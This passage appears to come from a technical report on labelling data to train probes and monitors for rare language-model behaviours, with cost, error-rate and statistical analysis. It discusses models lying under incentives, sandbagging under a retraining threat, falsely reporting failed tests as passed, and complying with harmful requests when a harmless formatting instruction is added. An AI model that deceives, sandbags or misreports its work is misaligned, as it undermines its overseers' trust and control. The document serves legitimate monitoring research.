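Here $n$ is the number of judged outputs, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of known negatives and known positives on which the developer measured the judge. When the behaviour is rare, $\pi^2$ is tiny, so uncertainty about the sensitivity adds little to the standard error, while uncertainty about the specificity has almost full weight. With 10,000 judged outputs, 500 known negatives and 50 known positives, the standard error is 0.73 percentage points, which is too large to usefully estimate a prevalence of 0.5%.

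Reading 500 random outputs and counting the positives would give a standard error of 0.32 points. So if the known negatives have to come from human reading anyway, the correction does worse than ignoring the judge. A developer who already has the human checks can get a better estimate from the confirmed positives. The reviewer confirmed 45, and the judge catches 90% of positives, so the pool holds about 45 / 0.90 = 50 positives, or 0.5%. This estimate doesn't need the judge's specificity because the reviewer has removed the false positives.

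The correction is more useful for quick comparisons between pools that nobody has reviewed. If the judge flags 2.4% of the replies to one set of prompts and 10% to another, the second set has a corrected prevalence of about 9%. An error of half a percentage point in the specificity wouldn't change which set to use.

Such comparisons assume that the judge errs at the same rate in both pools. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when prevalence changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is truly positive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly. He had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In his case study, using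 one model's error rates for both could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. A developer who changes the prompts to raise the prevalence should therefore measure the judge's error rates again on the new outputs.

### Prompts and incentives that draw out the behaviour

The most direct way to raise the prevalence of a rare behaviour is to choose prompts that elicit it more often, as Obeso and colleagues did by asking for many specific names and dates.

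It can be hard to guess which prompts will produce a rare behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2, an open model that almost always refused harmful requests. When the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, the model complied about 7% of the time, measured over 120 prompts with 100 replies to each. Standard safety tests miss this behaviour because they present harmful requests on their own. Xiao and Aranguri found it by comparing activations for the model's replies before and after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and grouping similar changes. At 7% prevalence, the judge in the running example would need to label about 1,600 outputs to produce 100 verified positives, and people would need to check about 130 of them.

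A probe trained on these positives might learn to detect the word limit if the negatives were refusals of plain requests, because only the positives would have the formatting instruction in their prompts. The developer can avoid this by taking the negatives from the same prompts, since about 93% of the replies to them are not harmful. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) documents a similar failure in one type of deception probe. Those probes detected the presence of a deceptive prompt rather than whether the model had deceived anyone, and flagged outputs that happened to be correct.

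A developer can also give the model an incentive to lie. For example, the prompt might tell a model acting as a sales assistant that it will lose the account if the customer walks away, then ask about a defect in the product. MASK, the benchmark that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for honesty, applies similar pressure. Its neutral questions first establish what the model believes, so that a false answer under pressure can be distinguished from a mistake. Some MASK prompts order the model to agree with a false claim, but a developer who wants sampled outputs should only give the model a reason to lie and let it choose whether to do so. Some replies will then be honest, and these make good negatives because the model gave them under the same pressure.

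Matched negatives don't make the positives representative, though. An incentive to please a customer produces lies to customers, and a probe trained on those lies may not detect a model hiding a failed test from its developer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while matching a probe to each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because they picked the best probe for each kind after seeing the results. The comparison still suggests that a developer should use several incentives, or decide in advance which kind of deception to monitor.

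Lies elicited under strong pressure may also be more obvious than lies in ordinary use, and so easier for the judge to catch. The judge's sensitivity on the elicited outputs would then overstate its sensitivity on ordinary ones.

### Sampling repeatedly and searching automatically

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a behaviour once in a hundred tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use *elicitation probability* to mean the share of a prompt's outputs that show a behaviour. They found many prompts with a probability below 1% but above zero, including harmful requests that the model nearly always refused. In one experiment, they drew 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, and increased this to 500 per prompt for topics where fewer than ten prompts had produced the behaviour.

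If a prompt has an elicitation probability $p$, the chance of at least one positive in $k$ outputs is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p$ = 0.5%, that is 39% with 100 outputs and 92% with 500. Sampling more outputs shows the developer which prompts to return to, but it doesn't by itself raise the prevalence, because the number of negatives grows just as fast.

For example, suppose 2% of prompts produce the behaviour in 20% of outputs, and the rest produce it in 0.1%. The overall prevalence is about 0.5%. If the developer samples only from the risky prompts, the prevalence rises to 20%, and getting 100 verified positives takes about 560 judged outputs and 110 human checks, plus the work of finding those prompts.

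This saving has two drawbacks. First, if the developer started with 1,000 prompts, only 20 of them are risky, so the 100 positives repeat the same few topics and the probe can learn those topics. Second, the new training set has no positives from the low-risk prompts, which produce about a fifth of the positives in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues found that such prompts can matter, because in their tests the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one.

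The paper's main result helps a developer decide whether to keep looking for better prompts. The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The paper reports that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose the best 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 1%, and the best 0.1% have at least 5%. The scores at those two points are −1.53 and −1.10, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.43. The best prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 14%, and the best in 100,000 about 28%.

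The forecasts are rough. Jones and colleagues made most of them from the probability of one specific output, which takes less compute than repeated sampling. In the smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the predicted probability for the worst prompt was off by 0.17 on average, which would be a large error in a forecast of 14%.

Researchers also use automated tools to write the prompts. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting dangerous instructions. They also tested whether a developer with a fixed budget should use a better model to write the prompts or a cheaper one to write more of them. The better model cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, and the cheaper one sometimes did better because it could write more. Their forecasts of which model to use were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for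 always picking the model that was more often the right choice.

Tools that optimise a prompt until the model misbehaves can raise the prevalence of a rare behaviour the most, but can also produce the least representative examples of it. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of prompt. A probe trained on the results could learn to recognise strange prompts that no user would write.

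A language model can also make variations on positives the developer has already found, although these are written rather than sampled. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried this with spam, starting from one to ten real messages. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as finding twice as many real ones. The probes got worse when the number of positives was increased to ten or twenty times the original. Some of the generated messages were very similar to one another, and the probes seemed to be learning the generator's style. With a subtler behaviour, the developer would also have to check whether each variation still showed it.

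### Letting a probe choose what to label

A developer who already has a probe, perhaps one trained on written examples, can run it on new outputs and label only the highest-scoring ones. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of positives while flagging 1% of negatives. If 0.5% of 10,000 outputs were positive, a probe with those rates would select about 21 of the 50 positives and 100 of the negatives, so about 18% of the selected outputs would be positive.

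| For 100 verified positives at 0.5% prevalence | Judge alone | Probe, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to generate | 22,200 | 51,700 |
| Outputs to judge | 22,200 | 630 |
| Human checks | 540 | 110 |

The second column assumes that the probe and the judge make mistakes independently. Because the probe misses more than half of the positives, the developer has to generate over twice as many outputs, but avoids most of the judging and human checking. This is worthwhile when the judge needs web searches or human time is expensive. It makes less sense when generation is the main cost, though a developer who already stores outputs and activations from normal use can screen them for almost nothing.

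A new probe trained on outputs that an old probe scored highly may learn only from positives the old one already recognises. If the old probe detects blunt lies and misses evasive ones, the new training set contains mostly blunt lies, and further rounds worsen the imbalance. Natarajan and colleagues' result on different kinds of deception makes this a serious concern. Test sets need even more care, because a test set of high-scoring outputs leaves out the positives that the probe misses.

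Active learning, a well-established family of methods, deals with part of this problem by choosing differently. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Train a model on a small random sample of labelled examples.
2. Use it to pick unlabelled examples on which it is uncertain, or which differ from those it has seen.
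3. Have a person label them.
4. Retrain and repeat until the budget runs out.

Labelling high-scoring outputs finds more positives per label, while labelling uncertain ones does more to correct the probe's mistakes. When there are very few positives, it seems sensible to label a mixture of the highest-scoring, uncertain and random outputs. Only the random outputs can reveal a kind of positive that the probe confidently scores low.

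A related shortcut is to use the probe itself to label data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a probe on 500 trusted labels about which of two replies people prefer, then uses it to label the rest of the data. Language models trained on the probe's labels did about as well as models trained on between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels. But neither answer is rare in that task. At 0.5% prevalence, even a probe with a 1% false positive rate would produce more false positives than true ones, so a person would still have to check the probe's positives.

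### Reading what the judge did not flag

The human checks establish which flagged outputs are real positives, but they don't reveal the positives that the judge missed. Medical researchers face the same problem. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that measuring a test's accuracy usually requires an independent diagnosis for everyone, but doctors tend to confirm only the positive results. A developer who reads only flagged outputs can calculate the judge's precision but not its sensitivity. The sensitivity of 0.90 in the running example would then be a guess, and so would any prevalence calculated from it.

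The only way to find out is to read a large random sample of the unflagged outputs. In the example, five positives remain among 9,756 unflagged outputs, or about one in 1,950. If a person reads 300 of these and finds no positives, they can be 95% confident that the share of positives among the unflagged outputs is below about 3/300, or 1%. That still allows for 98 missed positives. The judge would then have caught only 45 out of 143, a sensitivity of 31%. To show that the sensitivity is at least 80%, the person would have to read about 2,600 unflagged outputs without finding a positive, more than ten times the number of flagged outputs. In this example they would probably find one or two, and then need to read more.

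Missed positives take less reading to find in a pool with more positives. At 5% prevalence, the judge misses 50 positives in 10,000 outputs, or about one in 190 of those it doesn't flag. A developer can therefore measure the judge's sensitivity with much less reading on elicited outputs, but has to assume that it is the same on ordinary ones, an assumption that Fiedler found unreliable. Even a few hundred ordinary outputs are worth reading to rule out a judge that misses most positives.

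Reading more outputs where misses are likely also helps. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks. Neyman allocation divides the items into groups, labels more items from the groups whose results vary most, and weights the results to represent the whole set. On average, the paper's method needed 23% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy.

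A developer could group the unflagged outputs by an existing probe's score. If the probe gives high scores to 1% of them and catches 43% of the missed positives, reading about 100 outputs would find two of the five. The other three would be among some 9,650 outputs with low scores. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of those at random, each positive found represents nearly ten in the low-scoring group, so a single find could lower the estimated sensitivity from about 96% to 79%.

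## Language-model judges and human reviewers: price, accuracy and limits

The calculations so far have used a hypothetical judge and assumed human reviewers make no mistakes. Real labellers range from a short program that costs almost nothing to a person who spends half an hour looking up the claims in a single reply. The choice depends mainly on what the labeller needs to know. A labeller can check a trivia answer against an answer key, but has to search for a citation to find out whether it was made up. To call a false statement a lie, the labeller has to know what the model believed, which may not be clear from the text.

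### Programs with an answer key

If a question has one short correct answer, a program can label the monitored model's reply by comparing it with that answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, labelled between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models this way, without human labelling. They wanted a probe that detects whether a model took a name from memory or from the passage in its prompt. They first asked the model for the name without the passage, using three prompt formats. If any format produced the name, they deleted it from the passage, so that a correct completion had to come from memory. If none did, they left the name in, and a correct completion had to come from the passage.

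Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Brink and colleagues therefore also accepted names that a small language model rated as equivalent, and 10–12% of the completions matched only this way. Looser matching can also accept wrong answers, since two treaties signed in the same city can have nearly identical names.

Obeso and colleagues labelled their trivia answers similarly, drawing five answers to each question and having a judge compare each with the known correct one. They kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This removes lucky guesses, but it also removes questions the model answers inconsistently, so the remaining answers may be easier for a probe to classify than ordinary ones.

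These examples are sampled outputs with nearly free labels, so cheap labels don't always require written or instructed text. But the examples are short answers, and probes trained on short answers do worse on long replies, which have no answer key.

### A single judge call

A language-model judge can label outputs without an answer key. At the earlier estimate of 0.6 cents for a 2,000-token reading, labelling 8,000 outputs costs 48 dollars. Judges work best for behaviour visible in the text. For example, Xiao and Aranguri had GPT-5-mini decide whether replies complied with harmful requests, and checked its labels against human ones.

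Judges seem to do better when the question is specific. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o six yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, two of them firm constraints and four about quality. Human auditors reviewed 600 of its decisions and agreed with 90.9%, with the criteria weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. This suggests asking a judge whether a reply claims to have run a test that does not appear in the log, rather than whether the reply is misleading.

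A much smaller model can replace the expensive judge after some training. Xie and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict GPT-4o's decisions from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. On a weighted count, the probe matched 87.5% of those decisions, compared with 51.8% when Qwen3-1.7B wrote out its verdicts. In this setup, the probe produces the labels, using activations from a different model than the one being monitored.

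The 87.5% is the probe's agreement with GPT-4o, so the probe's errors can add to GPT-4o's own. If people disagree with GPT-4o on 9.1% of decisions and the probe disagrees with it on 12.5%, the probe could disagree with people on as many as 21.6%. That risk isn't worth taking for a developer who would save only part of 48 dollars. The saving matters more when a judge has to score millions of outputs, as in the reinforcement learning that Xie and colleagues had in mind.

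A judge cannot tell whether an obscure paper exists just by reading carefully. Obeso and colleagues tested this by asking two Llama models whether sentences from the models' own earlier replies contained fabrications. The verdicts had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers. On long replies, the AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the models for the task barely helped. A stronger judge would know more facts, but the names that most need checking are often too obscure for any model to have learned.

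### A judge with web search

For long replies, Obeso and colleagues gave the judge a search tool. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Claude 4 Sonnet receives the original question and the complete reply.
2. It picks out people, organizations, places, dates, quantities and citations, and copies the shortest piece of text that contains each one.
3. It searches the web for evidence about each item.
4. It marks the item as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and adds a short explanation.
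5. A program looks for the copied text in the reply and discards any item that does not match exactly.
6. The researchers count the unsupported and unverifiable items as fabrications and the rest as sound.

Step 4 requires an item to be both real and correct in its context. If a reply credits a court opinion to a real judge who didn't write it, the name counts as an error. Claude, the labeller, occasionally commented on claims that the reply never made. Step 5 removes those comments by exact matching, but it can't remove a wrong verdict on text that does appear in the reply.

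The prompt also affects the error rates. Its instructions to ignore small technicalities and look for things the model has clearly made up probably make Claude less sensitive to minor mistakes. The instructions to be sceptical of obscure, highly specific claims and not to guess move some true facts into the unverifiable group.

Each reply cost about 70 cents and took about 45 seconds to label. At that price, labelling the 8,000 long replies cost about 5,600 dollars for each of the two main Llama models, and labelling the 2,000 replies cost about 1,400 dollars for each of the three other models. The long replies used for training cost about 15,400 dollars in total, before any test data. Labelling a reply this way costs over 100 times as much as a plain judge call, but one search-based reading yields many labels. If a reply contains 20 checkable items, each label costs about 3.5 cents.

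#### What the audit measured

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in three ways. In one, a person searched for evidence on 50 items without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude on 84% of the items. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%. The person saw only items that Claude had already picked out, so this check couldn't reveal a fabrication that Claude had skipped.

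The researchers recorded the position of each of the 904 errors planted in Wikipedia passages, so the errors Claude missed can be counted. Claude found 729 of them, or 80.6%. Whenever it picked out an item that contained a planted error, it labelled the item correctly. All 175 misses therefore happened in step 2, when Claude chose what to check.

The false alarms, on 15.8% of the items from unaltered text, happened later, when Claude found no evidence or misjudged what it found. A second pass that looks only for skipped items should raise the sensitivity, and better searches or a separate class for unverifiable items should reduce the false alarms.

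Some errors lie in how a claim connects people, institutions or events, rather than in a single name or date. One item in the data says that the US Senate never ratified something because of opposition from Senator Henry Jackson. The Senate and the senator are both real, so any error must be in the connection between them. Claude sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases, but a procedure that looks for names and dates is likely to miss other errors of this kind.

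The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 test replies and scored their probes against the new labels. The AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the larger one, so the choice between these two judges hardly affected the scores. This is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, since two models from the same company may share many blind spots.

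### Agreement and kappa

Most studies report how often a judge and a person give the same label, but this agreement rate is easy to misread when positives are rare. In the first worked example, where 50 of 1,000 outputs were fabricated and the judge flagged 192, the judge agreed with the true labels on 83.8% of outputs, whereas a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed on 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept its own share of positives:

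$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the judge above, $p_e$ is 0.192 × 0.05 + 0.808 × 0.95 = 0.777, so kappa is (0.838 − 0.777) / (1 − 0.777), or about 0.27. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own. They took 20 conversations from each of their six outside data sets, and two of the researchers scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how much was at stake. After the scores were converted to high or low stakes, researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of conversations on average and with each other on 77.6%. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts, many requiring cultural knowledge, that are meant to provoke harmful replies. Researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 75.0% of those conversations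 and with each other on 58.3%.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than people do can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. If each person is right 87% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each would agree with a perfect judge on 87% of conversations and with another person on 0.87² + 0.13² = 77%. These figures are almost exactly the reported averages.

However, this doesn't show that GPT-4o is nearly perfect. The researchers had removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as borderline or uncertain, so the comparison leaves out the hardest cases. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 percentage points for agreement with GPT-4o and 14 for agreement between people. And if people and GPT-4o make the same mistake, the comparison counts it as agreement.

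#### Rejecting the best judge on price

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn short lists of facts into sentences. This produced about 102,000 outputs, and they needed a judge to score from 1 to 5 how faithfully each one followed its list. They scored 540 outputs themselves to tune the judge's prompt, then another 108 that they kept out of the tuning.

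| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning outputs | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out outputs | Exact agreement, held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 5 instead of a 1 counts 16 times as much as a 5 instead of a 4. On the held-out outputs, Kimi exactly matched the human score 77 times and Opus 76 times, but Opus had the higher kappa, which suggests that its mistakes were smaller.

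Opus agreed best with human reviewers on both samples, but Kochelka and colleagues found it too expensive for the full set and chose Kimi. That choice seems reasonable because their held-out kappas differ by 0.044, which is too small a difference to measure reliably with 108 outputs.

The researchers used DeepSeek while tuning the judge prompt, and its kappa fell from 0.555 on the tuning outputs to 0.350 on the held-out ones. A developer who revises a prompt until the judge agrees with 500 human labels should expect lower agreement on new outputs, and needs fresh human labels to measure the drop.

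Judges' scores can agree well overall and still be biased in a way that affects the results. The researchers in this study tested whether models followed lists less faithfully when the lists contained deliberately false facts. The false facts lowered faithfulness by 0.049 points according to Kimi's scores and by 0.177 according to DeepSeek's. In the human-scored sample, Kimi's scores exceeded the human ones by 0.35 points for true facts and by 0.16 for false ones. That difference of 0.19 points is larger than either judge's estimate of the effect.

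The same problem can arise when a judge labels training data, and a probe may then copy the judge's bias. Reporting agreement separately for each topic, length and kind of prompt makes this bias easier to find. The developer should also be careful about telling the judge how an output came about. When Kochelka and colleagues told DeepSeek which lists were true, false or fictional, its scores rose by 0.148 points and its weighted kappa fell from 0.592 to 0.499.

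### High agreement with low sensitivity

To check a judge that flags a rare behaviour, a developer might have a person read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs. Suppose the person finds that the judge was right about 85% of the flagged outputs and 96% of the unflagged ones. The judge was then right about 362 of the 400 (90.5%), and kappa is 0.81. Most readers would take these figures as signs of a good judge.

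Now suppose the judge flags only 1% of all outputs. If the same rates hold for a pool of 10,000, the counts are:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Judge does not flag | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| Total | 481 | 9,519 | 10,000 |

The judge found 85 of an estimated 481 positives, a sensitivity of 17.7%. The person found only eight positives in the sample of unflagged outputs, but each output in that sample represents 49.5 in the pool. The 4% error rate therefore amounts to 396 missed positives among the 9,900 unflagged outputs. Kappa for the whole pool is 0.28.

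If $f$ is the share of outputs that the judge flags, $P$ the share of flagged outputs that are truly positive, and $N$ the share of unflagged outputs that are truly negative, then:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{fP}{fP + (1-f)(1-N)}$$

Suppose a judge flags 1% of outputs ($f$ = 0.01) and 85% of those flags are correct ($P$ = 0.85). To reach 90% sensitivity, about 99.9% of the unflagged outputs must be true negatives ($N$ ≈ 0.999). If $N$ is 0.99, sensitivity is only 46%, and a sample of 200 unflagged outputs is too small to reliably distinguish the two values.

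To plan a labelling budget or estimate prevalence from agreement on a balanced sample, the developer therefore also has to know what share of outputs the judge flags, and weight the two halves of the sample accordingly. Planted errors are a cheaper way to measure sensitivity because the developer knows where every positive is, which is why Obeso and colleagues' 80.6% is informative.

### Using several judges

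A developer who can't afford an accurate judge for every output can screen them all with a cheap judge and use the accurate one only on the outputs that the cheap one flags. In the earlier example, the cheap judge flagged 244 of 10,000 outputs, of which 45 were positives and 199 were negatives. Even at 70 cents each, the price of Obeso and colleagues' search, checking those 244 would cost about 171 dollars, compared with 7,000 for all 10,000. The accurate judge can remove false positives, but it can't recover the five positives that the cheap judge missed.

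This arrangement suits searches for rare positives, where most outputs need only a quick rejection. It would have helped Kochelka and colleagues less, because they wanted average scores for all the outputs.

Running two judges on every output and labelling it positive only if both flag it can also reduce false positives, as long as the judges make different errors. If both have a specificity of 0.98 and err independently, only 0.04% of negatives will be flagged by both, or about 4 of the 9,950 in the example. If the second judge also flags half of the first judge's false positives, about 100 remain. Requiring both flags also lowers sensitivity. If each judge independently catches 90% of positives, only 81% will be flagged by both.

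If a flag from either judge is enough, the pair would catch 99% of positives but would also flag about 4% of negatives, or 394 outputs. This rule is better if people will check the flags anyway and missed positives are the greater concern. Whether one flag or two are required, the developer has to measure the combined error rates on trusted labels. The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is the best case, and two judges with similar training and the same prompt will probably do worse.

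A second judge also helps find outputs that need human attention. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so a reviewer will find more mistakes per hour by reading the disagreements than by reading outputs at random. The reviewer still has to read some outputs on which the judges agree, because mistakes that both judges make appear only there.

### Human reviewers

The price of human review depends on the reviewer's wage and how long an output takes to check. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a three-minute reading costs $1.50. Looking up the names, dates and citations in a long reply could easily take half an hour, or $15. Review by a doctor or lawyer would cost several times as much.

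| Labeller | Price per reply | Price for 8,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Program with an answer key | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| One judge call, no search | 0.6 cents | $48 |
| Judge with web search | 70 cents | $5,600 |
| Person, three minutes per reply | $1.50 | $12,000 |
| Person, half an hour per reply | $15 | $120,000 |

Obeso and colleagues paid 70 cents for a search-based label, which would buy 84 seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour. Few people could verify a reply full of citations that quickly. This explains why their human check covered only 50 items, and why most projects use people to measure a language-model judge's accuracy rather than to replace the judge.

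Human reviewers also make mistakes, which the formula for the cost of a verified positive ignored. Suppose a reviewer checks the 244 flagged outputs and labels 90% of both the positives and the negatives correctly. The reviewer confirms about 40 of the 45 real positives, but also about 20 of the 199 negatives, so only 67% of the "verified" positives are real. The 10% error rate has such a large effect because the flagged outputs contain over four times as many negatives as positives.

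A second reviewer could read only the 60 or so outputs that the first one confirmed. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and errs independently, about 36 real positives and 2 false ones remain, a precision of 95%. This adds about 60 readings and loses about four real positives. It is usually worthwhile when positives are rare, although reviewers who follow the same unclear guidelines won't err independently.

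Two people who had worked on McKenzie and colleagues' paper disagreed on how to label more than a fifth of the conversations, because "high-stakes" leaves a lot to judgement. Before paying for thousands of labels, a developer can have two people label a few dozen outputs separately and discuss their disagreements. If they still disagree, the guidelines probably need to define the behaviour more clearly, and a more expensive reviewer won't fix that.

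### What the text can't settle

A false statement is a lie only if the model had reason to know better and meant to mislead. A reviewer with a search engine can establish that a statement is false, but can't tell from the statement alone whether the model was lying or had learned the wrong fact. Sandbagging, which means deliberately giving poor answers, raises the same difficulty. An incorrect answer to a chemistry question looks the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly.

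Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If they are right, a larger labelling budget won't solve the problem, because the most careful reviewer sees the same text as the cheapest judge. Several approaches try to address this by adding evidence from outside the model's reply.

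#### Testing what the model knows

The most common approach is to establish separately what the model knows, as MASK and Liars' Bench do. A reviewer can then compare the suspect answer with the model's normal one instead of guessing the model's beliefs from a single answer.

The result depends on how strict the test is. Brink and colleagues counted a name as known if any of three prompts produced it, because they wanted to be sure that the names they called unknown weren't in the model's memory. A developer labelling lies needs to be sure instead that the model does know the fact. Suppose a model recalls a fact 30% of the time. If its attempts were independent, it would pass the any-of-three test 66% of the time, and its later mistakes would look like lies. It would get all five answers right, as Obeso and colleagues required, only about 0.2% of the time.

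Even the strict test shows only what the model answers in a neutral conversation. The user's wording might lead the model to misunderstand a question it can normally answer, or to accept a false premise. The test also doesn't rule out the possibility, raised by Smith and colleagues, that the model is only playing a role.

#### Putting the facts in the transcript

A developer can also use settings where the relevant fact is already in the model's context. If a coding agent's log includes a failed test but its report lists all tests as passed, the reviewer doesn't need to determine whether the model had the correct information.

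But a model can overlook or override what is in its prompt. One list in Kochelka and colleagues' study gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, and the instructions required the model to preserve every value exactly. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. It misreported the list, but probably because it fell back on its memory. Brink and colleagues likewise found that models made as many as 70% more errors when they drew on the wrong source. A contradiction between a log and a report is therefore strong evidence that the report is false, but weaker evidence that the model lied.

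#### Changing the incentive

The natural way to check for sandbagging is to compare a model's answers to the same questions with and without a reason to do badly. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under a neutral prompt, but only 50 when the prompt includes a warning that a high score will lead to retraining. If it still gets the original 20 questions wrong, the warning accounts for 30 of the 50 wrong answers.

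Comparing a model's answers with and without a warning shows a change in the error rate more easily than it labels a particular answer. To find questions where the warning probably causes the error, the developer can ask each question several times with and without it, and keep those that the model always gets wrong with the warning and always gets right without it. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one makes each label more expensive. The developer also needs a control prompt with an irrelevant warning of the same length, to check whether the extra text is simply distracting the model.

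A model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence, and Cooney and Africa used it to verify the beliefs of their model organisms. The reasoning is useful when it includes a plan to mislead, but the absence of such a plan proves little, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

Smith and colleagues consider several such workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. Their objection is most serious for a detector meant to identify intent. A developer can sometimes avoid it by choosing a target that the evidence does settle, such as whether a report contradicts the log. A probe trained on this target would also flag honest mistakes, which the developer may want to catch anyway. A high score would show that the probe detects false reports, but the labels would not support calling it a lie detector.

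## Random label errors and what they do to a probe

Every labeller described so far makes mistakes, so a probe trains on some wrong labels. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and which outputs they belong to. *Random label errors* are the easiest to analyse, because the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is truly positive. For example, a judge that errs at random might miss 10% of fabrications, whether blatant or subtle, and wrongly flag 2% of sound outputs, whatever their length or topic. Real judges don't err this evenly, but the random case has exact formulas, and results that don't match them can show that a judge's errors aren't random.

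### What the probe learns from the labels

A probe trained on a judge's labels learns to predict the judge's verdict. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an output with certain activations is truly positive, and $\tilde\eta$ the probability that the judge marks it positive. If $F$ is the judge's false-positive rate (1 minus its specificity), then:

$$\tilde\eta = Se\,\eta + F(1-\eta) = F + (Se - F)\,\eta$$

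For the judge in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, this is $0.02 + 0.88\,\eta$. The judge labels 2% of certain negatives and 90% of certain positives as positive, and the rate rises linearly with $\eta$ between the two.

Because the line rises, an output that is more likely to be positive is also more likely to get a positive mark. A probe that learned each output's probability of a positive mark exactly would therefore rank outputs in the correct order, and its AUROC would be as high as if every label had been right. This holds for any judge whose sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate. If the two are equal, the line is flat and the labels contain no information.

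The standard reference on errors of this kind is *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues published *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* in 2015. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), they were the first to show that optimising AUROC on labels with such errors leads to the same solution as optimising it on clean ones. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the result to a broad range of errors that also depend on the individual example, so optimising AUROC can still give the correct ranking when the errors aren't perfectly random.

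Random label errors change the probe's probabilities. An output with a 0.5% chance of being positive has a 2.4% chance of being marked positive, so the probe's estimate will be nearly five times too high. The errors also change which threshold is suitable. If a judge catches only 40% of positives, even an output that is certain to be positive has only a 40% chance of being marked positive. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the monitor would almost never raise an alarm, though its ranking might be excellent.

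A developer who knows the judge's error rates can undo the shift by computing $(\tilde\eta - F)/(Se - F)$, which turns a probe output of 0.24 into 0.25. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to one output instead of a whole pool, and it is just as sensitive to a small error in the estimated specificity when positives are rare. It is often simpler to set the threshold by how many alarms reviewers can handle, such as the top 1% of outputs, because that requires only the ranking.

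A real probe won't learn the marked probabilities exactly, for two reasons. The first is that the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1, while the marked probabilities in the example stay between 0.02 and 0.90. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* shows that if the true probability depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, the marked probability depends on the same weighted sum, but through a different curve. A probe fitted with a sigmoid can therefore end up with somewhat different weights. The paper recommends the Isotron, an algorithm that learns the curve along with the weights.

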